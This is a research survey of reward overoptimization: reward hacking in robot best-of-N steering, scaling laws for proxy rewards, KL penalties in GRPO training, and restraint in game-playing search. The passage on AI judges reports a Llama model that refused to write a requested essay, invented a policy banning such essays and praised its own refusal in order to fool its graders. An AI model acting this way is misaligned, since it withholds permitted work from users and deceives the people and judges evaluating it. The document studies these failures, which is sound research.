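Errors in a proxy can cause physical harm when the agent controls a robot. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that has to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as a rule against touching a person's hand. At each decision, the robot's model proposes up to 75 short movements, and a second simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into this second simulator but did not change the world in which the robot acted.

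They ran each of 60 tasks ten times, for 600 episodes per setting. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely, with the share that included any safety violation in brackets.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Always taking the top score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of 10 cm in predicted positions | 44.5% (9.8%) | 45.8% (8.2%) |
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% (7.8%) | 53.0% (5.2%) |
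| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% (9.5%) | 52.2% (7.2%) |

Without any selection, the robot finished safely in 43.8 per cent of episodes and broke a rule in 10.3 per cent. For the two errors in the arm's response, soft selection therefore gained 8 to 9 points over no selection. Very soft selection lost most of this gain because it used the scores too little.

The advantage over hard maximizing is less certain, at a little over 4 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. The soft settings in the table are also the best of four that Khattar and colleagues tried, chosen from the same results. Soft selection with a faulty simulator beat hard maximizing with a perfect one, which achieved 49.8 per cent. This may be due to chance, or to the score, which covers only the next five control steps. The movement with the top score therefore isn't always the best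 one for the whole task, even when every prediction is accurate.

Averaged over all the tasks and errors, choosing the top-ranked of 75 candidate movements was still better than having only one candidate, at 47.0 per cent against 43.8. Only in some groups of tasks did true reward peak and then fall as the number of candidates grew. In the hardest tasks involving a person, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion was 82 per cent with 30 candidates and 70 per cent with 75. A longer run of the same tasks gave 77 and 64 per cent. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these figures show that true reward can fall in this way but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

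A safety filter doesn't solve the problem, because a wider search finds more movements whose danger the simulator fails to predict, and no rule that relies on the simulator's predictions can remove them. Saved decisions under the random position error were re-examined with a rule that considers only movements the simulator predicts to be safe. The number of decisions at which this rule chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

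### How true reward rises and falls with optimization

Gao and colleagues had already measured the rise and fall of true reward in language models in 2022. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward had 6 billion. Two simple formulas fitted their results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let true reward be zero at the start. Then

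best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. We can use these values to calculate how much of the peak gain an agent achieves if it stops too soon or too late.

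| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

An agent that stops at half the ideal KL divergence loses about half as much true reward as one that goes to double. Stopping too early is therefore a fairly minor mistake, as long as the proxy behaves like those in the experiment. The cost of computing also limits how far best-of-n can over-optimize the proxy. If true reward peaks at n = 100, then according to the formula it returns to zero at about 5 million samples per answer, which no ordinary product would use.

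Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both raised the peak true reward, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A developer with a poor proxy may therefore gain more from collecting data than from tuning the amount of restraint. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

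### Why a KL penalty resembles early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained agents with KL penalties of different sizes. At any given KL divergence, the penalized agents had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized agent but the same true reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against KL divergence. They therefore compared its effect to early stopping, or ending training before the true reward falls. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

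A simplified model of training shows why the two methods are so alike. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every answer y by exp(η·r(y)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, where r(y) is the proxy reward and η is a small step size. After k steps, the policy is proportional to

p(y) exp(kη·r(y)).

The KL-regularized agent's policy is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β). Stopping training after k steps with learning rate η gives the same policy when β = 1/(kη). In the shop, with η = 0.01, stopping after 10 steps gives the same agent as training to the end with β = 10, and stopping after 5 steps gives the agent with β = 20.

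Real training changes a network's parameters using a limited number of samples, so it follows this path only roughly. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, an algorithm that also discourages large changes between one step and the next. This restriction seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for departing from the original policy, and they couldn't explain the difference.

### Penalties against an AI judge

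More recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model that grades answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the true judge. Smaller judges learned from its grades and then supplied the rewards for training other models. Some of the smaller judges graded answers immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

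Every model trained with an immediate judge ended up exploiting it. Most of them eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With larger judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

Liu and colleagues then took the largest immediate judge, with 14 billion parameters, and added KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The trained model exploited the judge in a similar way with every penalty and with none. Although this judge was weaker than gpt-oss-120b, its agreement with that model on a fixed set of test answers was 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement. It still failed once a model was trained against it.

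The experiment doesn't show that stronger restraint would fail. In the training objective Liu and colleagues give, the penalty applies to the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word), and the algorithm rescales rewards to a standard deviation of one. At a coefficient of 0.1, a 500-token answer could diverge by 500 nats in total and incur a penalty of only a tenth of a standard deviation. By this measure, even the largest penalty was light. A much heavier one would keep the model closer to its starting point, as stopping training earlier also does.

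Models trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better, and got high grades from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. This strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which grades the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent.

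An experiment can overstate the performance cost of restraint whenever the maximizer learns to fool the final judge too. For example, if gpt-oss-120b's grades count as true reward, a restrained model that writes the requested essay appears to perform worse than one that refuses to. Public rankings that buyers consult can overstate the cost for the same reason.

### Penalties when confidence is the reward

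A KL penalty looked more useful in one part of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to write programs and rewarded it for being confident instead of right. They compared four measures of confidence, with no penalty and with a KL penalty of 0.005. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at the peak and at the end of training.

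| Measure of confidence | No penalty | KL penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from random guessing at each token (self-certainty) | 15.2, then 9.3 | 15.0, then 13.0 |
| Low uncertainty about each token | 16.6, then 13.9 | 16.0, then 12.7 |
| Probability of the tokens written | 15.1, then 13.9 | 15.3, then 14.2 |
| Lead of the likeliest token over the next | 15.0, then 13.3 | 15.9, then 14.1 |

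The largest benefit, 3.7 points, is in the first row, but the penalized run there ended at step 80 and the unpenalized one at step 200, so part of the gap may come from 120 extra steps of harmful training. In the other three rows, the final results average 13.7 per cent both with and without the penalty. The test has 279 problems, so differences of a point or so could easily be chance.

The penalty did change how the models failed. With self-certainty as the reward, the unpenalized model's answers shrank from about 7,350 tokens to about 600, which left little room for reasoning. The penalized model's answers were still about 1,460 tokens long when its run ended. With the other three measures, the unpenalized models were eventually writing answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum length, while the penalized ones wrote answers of just over 1,000. Jin and colleagues conclude that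 the penalty moderates the collapse for self-certainty but doesn't fully prevent it, and that it helps with the last two measures. A model trained on the results of real tests didn't collapse.

### Comparing with a maximizer that stops in time

Whether restraint improves true reward in these experiments depends mainly on which maximizer the restrained agent is compared with, which is why the results seem to disagree. The next table gives performance costs calculated from the two studies that report both a peak and a final result. A negative cost means the restrained agent did better. All figures are in percentage points.

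| Restrained method | Both at the end of the run | Only the maximizer stops at its peak | Both stop at their peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, GSM8K | −9.6 | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| Caution, MATH-500 | −1.6 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Caution, BigBench-Hard | −9.3 | +6.3 | −1.2 |
| KL penalty, self-certainty | −3.7 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| KL penalty, low uncertainty | +1.2 | +3.9 | +0.6 |
| KL penalty, probability of tokens | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
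| KL penalty, lead over next token | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The restrained agent beats the maximizer in six of the seven cases when both run to the end, but in only one when the maximizer alone stops at its peak. When both stop at their peaks, cautious agents keep a small advantage, while the KL penalty changes the result by less than a point in either direction. Caution may help more because it changes which answers score highly, whereas the KL penalty mostly changes how far the agent optimizes the same score.

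Early stopping can only choose among the policies that unpenalized training passes through, so a penalty can do more if it leads training through different ones. In the diabetes simulation described earlier, for example, a penalty on how often patients reached each condition worked far better than a penalty on each dose.

A competitor can stop at the peak only if it measures true reward. The table makes stopping there look easier than it is, because its peaks come from the test problems themselves. Large losses are still fairly easy to detect. At each setting, a developer needs about 240 checked answers to distinguish 79.3 per cent correct from 71.5 per cent at two standard errors, and about 1,100 to detect caution's 3.3-point advantage over the reward model's peak. A company that checks a few hundred outcomes before each release would probably catch the worst overoptimization, so a restrained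 rival shouldn't assume the maximizer's product will be visibly worse.

Those checks are much less useful against rare disasters. If one answer in 1,000 does serious harm, a developer who checks 240 answers has a 79 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Early stopping based on average quality would then leave the harm in place. A quantilizer still caps how much more common such an answer can become than under the reference policy, but none of these experiments measured the benefit of that protection.

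## Experiments and training recipes in which answers can be checked

Verifiable rewards are the hardest test for mild optimizers. When a program can check an answer, the proxy reward is close to the true reward, so a maximizer has few errors to exploit and restraint is less useful. In published comparisons, adding or strengthening a small KL penalty usually changes accuracy by less than two points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. But the usual penalties are too small to limit the final policy much, so these comparisons are poor evidence of how much performance would fall under stronger restraint.

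Getting the proxy this close to the true reward takes some work. *DAPO* (2025) rewrote competition problems so that every answer was an integer, because programs can misread formulas. A checker also tests only part of what users want. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers in a set format, and the model sometimes left the reasoning section blank. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes earned it by adding extra formatting tags.

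### How the KL penalty enters GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is a common way to train language models on verifiable rewards. It compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second network to predict how well the model will do. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two of eight answers are right.
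2. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
3. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, from its value when the model wrote the answer.
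4. Training also subtracts a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the next round begins.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes the quantity to maximize as the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

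Here A is the advantage, ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and ε is the clipping limit. Clipping compares the model with the recent version of itself that generated the answer, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy π_ref.

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires summing over the whole vocabulary at every position, so developers usually estimate it from the tokens in the sampled answers. If x is a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current model, the estimate is x − ln x − 1. In the earlier refund example, staff grant a refund 10 per cent of the time and the new policy does so half the time. Granting a refund gives x = 0.2 and an estimate of 0.81, and refusing gives x = 1.8 and an estimate of 0.21. These average 0.51 nats, which is the exact divergence. *Future-KL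 Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares this estimate with a simpler one, −ln x, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model. Both are right on average, but the simpler estimate can be negative for a single token.

This estimate is unbiased only if the tokens come from the current model, and in GRPO they often come from a slightly older version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. The correction matters most for tokens that have become rare. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and the current model gives it 0.01 per cent, so x is 1,000. The original estimate pushes the probability back up with a weight of x − 1, or 999. If the model has barely changed since sampling, the corrected estimate has a weight of about ln x, or 6.9. The paper reports that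 very large weights made training noisy and unstable.

### Comparisons with different penalties

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and without one. They repeated the comparison with two modified rewards. One adds a bonus for short answers, and the other adds a "self-aligned" bonus for answers that are much more probable given the question than without it.

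In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, on 20,000 problems. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares two penalty sizes for a model that interprets satellite images. *Where to Look* (2026) makes the same comparison for a model that must move to a target viewpoint.

The table gives scores in per cent. A positive performance cost means that the more restrained model did worse.

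| Experiment | More restrained | Less restrained | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, right-or-wrong reward, β = 0.001 against none | 53.37 | 53.97 | +0.60 |
| The same, with a bonus for short answers | 52.64 | 52.82 | +0.18 |
| The same, with the self-aligned bonus | 54.13 | 53.31 | −0.82 |
| Hong and colleagues, MathVista, penalty against none | 60.5 | 64.1 | +3.6 |
| Hong and colleagues, MathVerse, penalty against none | 37.5 | 38.9 | +1.4 |
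| Satellite images, average of four scores, β = 0.04 against 0.001 | 51.5 | 52.7 | +1.2 |
| *Where to Look*, β = 0.05 against 0.01 | 15.0 | 9.4 | −5.6 |

The scores in the first row are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. The untrained model averaged 41.48, so the penalized model achieved 95 per cent of the unpenalized model's improvement. About two thirds of the gap between the two trained models comes from one test set, GSM-symbolic, made up of school arithmetic problems with altered numbers. On the hardest set, problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the penalized model did slightly better.

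With the self-aligned bonus, however, the result was reversed, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.82 points and shortened answers from 602 tokens to 560. Han and colleagues think the bonus had come to dominate training, and they point out that, unlike the right-or-wrong reward, it isn't directly linked to accuracy. This fits the idea that restraint is more useful when part of the reward is an unchecked proxy, although such a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence.

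Hong and colleagues found the largest performance loss, 3.6 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. The penalized and unpenalized models scored within a point of each other on three of the four question types that the paper reports separately. On the fourth, statistical reasoning, the penalized model scored 69.4 and the unpenalized model scored 78.1.

They then weakened the penalty for right answers to hard problems. If d is the share of wrong answers in a group, each right answer's penalty is multiplied by 1 − exp(e(d − 1)), where e is about 2.718. With four right answers out of eight, the penalty is 74 per cent of its usual size, and with only one right answer it is 29 per cent. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1, higher than with a constant penalty or no penalty. But they also tried two other formulas, which reached 63.5 and 64.6, so some of the advantage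 may come from picking the best of three.

In *Where to Look*, training made the model worse at every penalty strength tested. Its success rate fell from 24.8 per cent before reinforcement learning to 15.0 per cent with the stronger penalty (β = 0.05) and 9.4 per cent with the weaker one (β = 0.01). The stronger penalty limited the damage, but this does not show that it would reduce performance only slightly where training works.

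### When training collapses without a penalty

Training can collapse without a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, this happened easily, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suggest that the cause may be specific to visual-spatial problems, since others had removed the penalty without trouble.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in small controlled tasks, with models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end. Without a penalty, GRPO's error rose during training. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 stabilized GRPO, but it measured departures from the model that had written the latest batch of answers, not from a trusted starting policy. Training reused each batch several times, and the penalty kept the model from moving too far from the data it was learning from. A maximizer would benefit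 from this kind of penalty too, because it raises the proxy reward.

However, a larger penalty doesn't always make training more stable. In the satellite experiment, the model trained with β = 0.04 wrote long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps, while training with β = 0.001 stayed steady. This unstable period may account for part of the 1.2-point gap in the table.

### Longer training and harder problems

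Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the gap grows with longer training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, describes a comparison by the developers of Skywork-OR1, who started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from R1's answers. With a KL penalty, the model's divergence from the reference policy soon fell towards zero, and its score on the 2024 AIME stopped improving. The developers then trained without the penalty.

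Hong and colleagues saw nearly the opposite. Their unpenalized model learned faster at first, but its accuracy later declined while the penalized model's kept rising. They attribute the decline to forgetting. Their reported score of 66.1 for the adjustable penalty is the highest reached during training, and the scores they compare it with are probably peaks too. If so, the 3.6-point disadvantage applies only if the developer stops training the unpenalized model before its accuracy declines.

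Hard problems could explain why a small KL penalty sometimes holds a model back. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty changes the model, pulling it back towards the reference policy. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 92 per cent chance of being all wrong. The model is therefore pulled back many times for each success it can learn from. The system in *DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues designed an adjustable penalty that weakens the pull on rare successes.

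The survey also reports that, in the Open-Reasoner-Zero experiments, a KL penalty seemed unnecessary for large-scale training and held back the growth of answer length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's formula may cause some of the growth in answer length, which many researchers take as a sign of deeper reasoning. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller correction than a token in a short wrong one.

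Limiting answer length also does not by itself reduce performance, and shorter answers take less compute to produce. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor slightly below one for each reasoning token. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average answer to school arithmetic problems fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent.

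### The trade-off with general abilities

Hong and colleagues found that their unpenalized model did better than the penalized one on reasoning but consistently worse on tests of general image understanding. Their full method, which combines the adjustable penalty with a correction for long wrong answers, raised scores on two general tests, from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU. A developer who compares only mathematics scores would therefore overestimate how much the penalty hurts performance in a product with many uses.

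Developers can also change the KL penalty during training. Hong and colleagues describe one system, MM-Eureka, that is trained on general reasoning without the penalty and then on specialized data with it. Another, OThink-MR1, gradually strengthens the penalty.

Training on several kinds of task at once can also prevent forgetting. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, and reports that this avoided the forgetting common when training moves from one kind of task to the next. A competitor with the resources for such broad training may keep its general abilities without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

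### What developers report using

Published recipes range from no penalty to one that varies by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows *DAPO* in dropping the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, keeps the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on openly available base models, includes a penalty. The table lists several more recipes that the survey describes.

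| Recipe | KL penalty | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain, with little or none for mathematics | Practical experience, without scores |
| *DAPO* | None | Reasoning models have to move far from their starting point |
| *UloRL* | None | Follows *DAPO* |
| *DeepTool* | None | Listed as a training setting |
| Skywork-OR1 | None | Comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model |
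| MiMo, SRPO and Dr. GRPO | None | Strong results without a penalty |
| Light-R1 and Logic-RL | Kept | Substantial gains with a penalty |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Kept | Follows the recipe for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Kept, with a moving reference policy | Prevents collapse into very short answers |

Only the Skywork-OR1 entry rests on a comparison of training with and without the KL penalty. Strong results from a recipe that omits the penalty don't show that omitting it helped, since the developers usually changed several other things too. In *DAPO*, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME with the full recipe, compared with 30 with basic GRPO. The paper divides this gain among five changes, such as loosening the clipping and discarding uninformative groups, but removing the KL penalty isn't one of them.

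*DAPO* argues instead that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty for moving is unnecessary. This is plausible for an ordinary language model that seldom reasons at length. Using a model that already reasons well as the reference policy does not always solve the problem. The Skywork-OR1 developers started with such a model, and the penalty still held it back.

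Most closed laboratories don't disclose whether they use a KL penalty. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model and DeepSeek's report on R1 both left out key training details. Published recipes therefore can't show what the companies with the most capable models do, and they may over-represent research groups that want others to adopt their methods.

### Moving the reference policy

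Ayoub and colleagues replace their reference policy with the current model at regular intervals. Rewarding short answers can make a model stop reasoning, and a penalty for changing too quickly helps prevent this. A fixed reference policy would also penalize useful changes made much earlier in training. They chose the penalty and interval that gave the highest accuracy without the reward for brevity, but they don't report scores for a fixed reference policy or for no penalty, so the benefit of refreshing the reference policy is unmeasured.

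The safety benefit of the penalty largely disappears when the reference policy moves. Suppose training converges before each refresh. Each period then repeats the exponential tilting described earlier, so after m periods the policy is proportional to

p(y) exp(m·r(y)/β),

where p is the original reference policy. The result is the same as training once with a fixed reference policy and a coefficient of β/m. In the shop, an agent with β = 20 makes the false promise to 8 per cent of customers. After one refresh and another period of training, it behaves like the agent with β = 10 and makes the promise to 32 per cent. After ten periods, the share is over 99.9 per cent.

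A moving reference policy therefore limits how fast the agent changes, but not how much it can eventually change. It could still provide some protection if people tested the model before each refresh and refused to adopt a bad one as the new reference policy.

### How much a one-point gap shows

The 0.60-point difference in Han and colleagues' main comparison is about as large as the sampling error. Their five test sets contain 13,736 questions, but the average gives each set equal weight, so the smaller sets add a lot of noise. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The true standard error is probably a little lower because both models answered the same questions.

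This calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores because they sample different answers during training. Han and colleagues do not report this variation for their comparison. Ayoub and colleagues warn that results from a single random seed can mislead, and they averaged their main mathematics results over three training runs, each evaluated ten times.

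If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, a researcher with three runs of each design could reliably detect a gap of about 1.6 points. Detecting a gap of 0.6 points would take about 22 runs of each. Few laboratories would pay for that many large training runs to choose one setting, which may be why developers often rely on experience.

Even the 3.6-point difference on MathVista is uncertain, because the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points if Hong and colleagues used the standard 1,000-question version. The evidence is therefore consistent with a small average loss on reasoning tests, and also with no loss for some models. Most of it comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than leading commercial systems.

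### Whether such small penalties restrain an agent

A penalty can stabilize training without limiting what the agent may eventually do. In the earlier right-or-wrong calculation, full training can multiply the agent's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). If the penalty applies to the whole answer's divergence, this factor is about 70 billion for β = 0.04 and a number with 435 digits for β = 0.001. GRPO's usual formula weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which at least doubles the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

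The KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 0.22 to limit the increase in odds to a factor of 100, which is comparable to a 0.01-quantilizer's cap. The largest coefficient reported in the comparisons above is 0.05.

A coefficient of 0.22 would clearly reduce performance on hard problems. By the same calculation, the agent would solve 96 per cent of problems that the reference policy solves 20 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of those that the reference policy solves once in 10,000 attempts. A company would need a better reference policy to compete on problems that hard. The one-point gaps in published comparisons can't be used to estimate this loss, because they were measured with much weaker penalties.

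Even without a penalty, clipping limits how much the model can change in each round of training, but the changes compound. If a token's probability starts at 1 per cent and can grow by about 20 per cent in each round, it can reach 50 per cent in about 22 rounds. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, which shortens this to about 16 rounds. Han and colleagues trained for 500 steps, so clipping alone would have left room for very large changes.

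Stopping training early limits how far a model drifts from its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. An unpenalized model trained for 500 steps may therefore be closer to its starting point than a penalized model trained for 5,000.

Models trained with β = 0.001 and β = 0 both stop well short of the highest possible reward, mostly because of limited training, so comparing them doesn't show how a mild optimizer differs from a maximizer. A better test would be to train a model with a coefficient near 0.2, or build a quantilizer from the same reference policy, and compare each with an unpenalized model given the same amount of compute. The test would also have to measure harm that the answer checker misses, because accuracy alone can show how much performance is lost through restraint but not how much harm is prevented.

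## Head-to-head results in games

In games, mild optimizers face opponents, and the rules define the true reward exactly. Chess and Go agents won more often the less they had to play like humans. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, a very light penalty for departing from human play worked slightly better than no penalty, but a heavy penalty halved the agent's score. The most successful Diplomacy agents used human data mainly to predict the other players and restrained their own moves very little.

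### Search with a penalty for unusual moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method called piKL. Each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximize

expected payoff − λ·KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where τᵢ is a reference policy that a neural network has learned by imitating human games. The coefficient λ does the same job as β in language-model training, and the solution is the same exponential tilting. But in a game the payoff of each move depends on what the others do, so piKL adjusts all the players' policies repeatedly until they settle.

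Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, and one move's expected payoff is 0.05 higher than another's. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the agent's odds of choosing the better move over the other are only 1.65 times a human's. That factor rises to 148 with λ = 0.01 and to about 5 × 10²¹ with λ = 0.001. A λ of 0.1 therefore restrains the agent considerably, while a λ of 0.001 matters only when two moves are almost equally good.

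### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. The standard version adds a bonus that favors moves with high probability under a neural network, and a setting called c_puct controls the size of the bonus. Earlier work had shown that this bonus acts roughly like a KL penalty. Jacob and colleagues used networks trained on human games and allowed 50 simulations per move. With that many simulations and payoffs from −1 to 1, the equivalent λ is about one seventh of c_puct.

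The searching agent played 1,000 games at each setting against the imitation network on its own. The table also shows how often the agent's first choice matched the human player's move in recorded games.

| Equivalent λ | Chess: win rate | Chess: human moves matched | Go: win rate | Go: human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% |
| 1.4 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
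| 0.7 | 79.5% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| 0.14 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.07 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

Every reduction in the penalty raised the win rate. The agents that played most like humans, at λ = 0.3, were also much stronger than the imitation network, because strong human players plan ahead and a network that only imitates them does not.

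These agents didn't play one another, but their win rates roughly suggest that restraint that looks mild can lose most games against a less restrained opponent. If the odds of winning multiply from one pairing to the next, the usual assumption behind Elo ratings, the λ = 0.3 agent would score about 30 per cent against the λ = 0.07 agent in chess and 21 per cent in Go. The λ = 1.4 agent would score 13 and 9 per cent against the same opponent.

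Not all of the estimated difference comes from the penalty, because the c_puct setting also controls how widely the search explores. Even the least restrained agent here relied on a network trained on human games and a very short search, whereas the strongest Go programs learn without human games. Jacob and colleagues found that one open-source program, KataGo, matched professional players' moves at most 43 per cent of the time. Superhuman play evidently differs considerably from human play, so staying close to humans in Go probably reduces performance more than the table suggests.

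### Seven-player Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, so players usually need allies to do well. These experiments used the no-press version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

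If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres, against rivals with 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, scores 43 per cent. Seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent.

On each turn, the agent built by Jacob and colleagues worked as follows:

1. The imitation network proposed up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
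2. A second network estimated how well each player would do after various combinations of these orders.
3. The search used piKL to find a policy for every player, and the agent picked its orders at random from its own policy.

Each agent played 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. In a tougher test, all seven seats were filled at random from a pool of eight agents. The pool always included RMBot, a strong agent that searches without a penalty. The table gives average scores in per cent.

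| λ | Against six imitators | In the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 36.8 |
| 0.01 | 44.2 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| 0.001 | 52.7 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| 0.0001 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.00001 | 46.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| No penalty | 46.5 | 31.7 | 32.2 |

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored nearly 7 percentage points more than the 14.3 per cent that the network would average against copies of itself. But in the mixed pool it scored less than half as much as the unrestrained RMBot, a gap of about 21 points. This is the clearest measurement of how much heavy restraint lowers performance in Diplomacy.

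With λ = 0.001, the agent scored 6.2 points higher than unpenalized search against the imitators, a lead of about 2.6 standard errors. In the mixed pool it led by only 1.2 points, about one standard error. Both leads may be inflated because 0.001 was the best of five values. The advantage of light regularization over none is therefore fairly well supported against human-like opponents but uncertain against stronger ones.

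The unpenalized agents in the table weren't full maximizers either. They chose only among orders that the imitation network had proposed, so they could not choose brilliant moves that humans hardly ever make. Such moves do occur. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position that is strong for France unless Austria finds one of exactly two replies, which random sampling would produce about once in a million attempts.

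### Conventions that self-play doesn't discover

The same paper introduced DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. DORA starts from random networks and searches for an equilibrium on each turn. To find moves that its network wouldn't generate, it takes promising orders, changes those of a few neighbouring units, and keeps any change that improves the result against the current equilibrium.

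DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. One agent built from human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA underperformed against six copies of the human-based agent. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that seven-player Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play may settle on one that doesn't fit with how people play.

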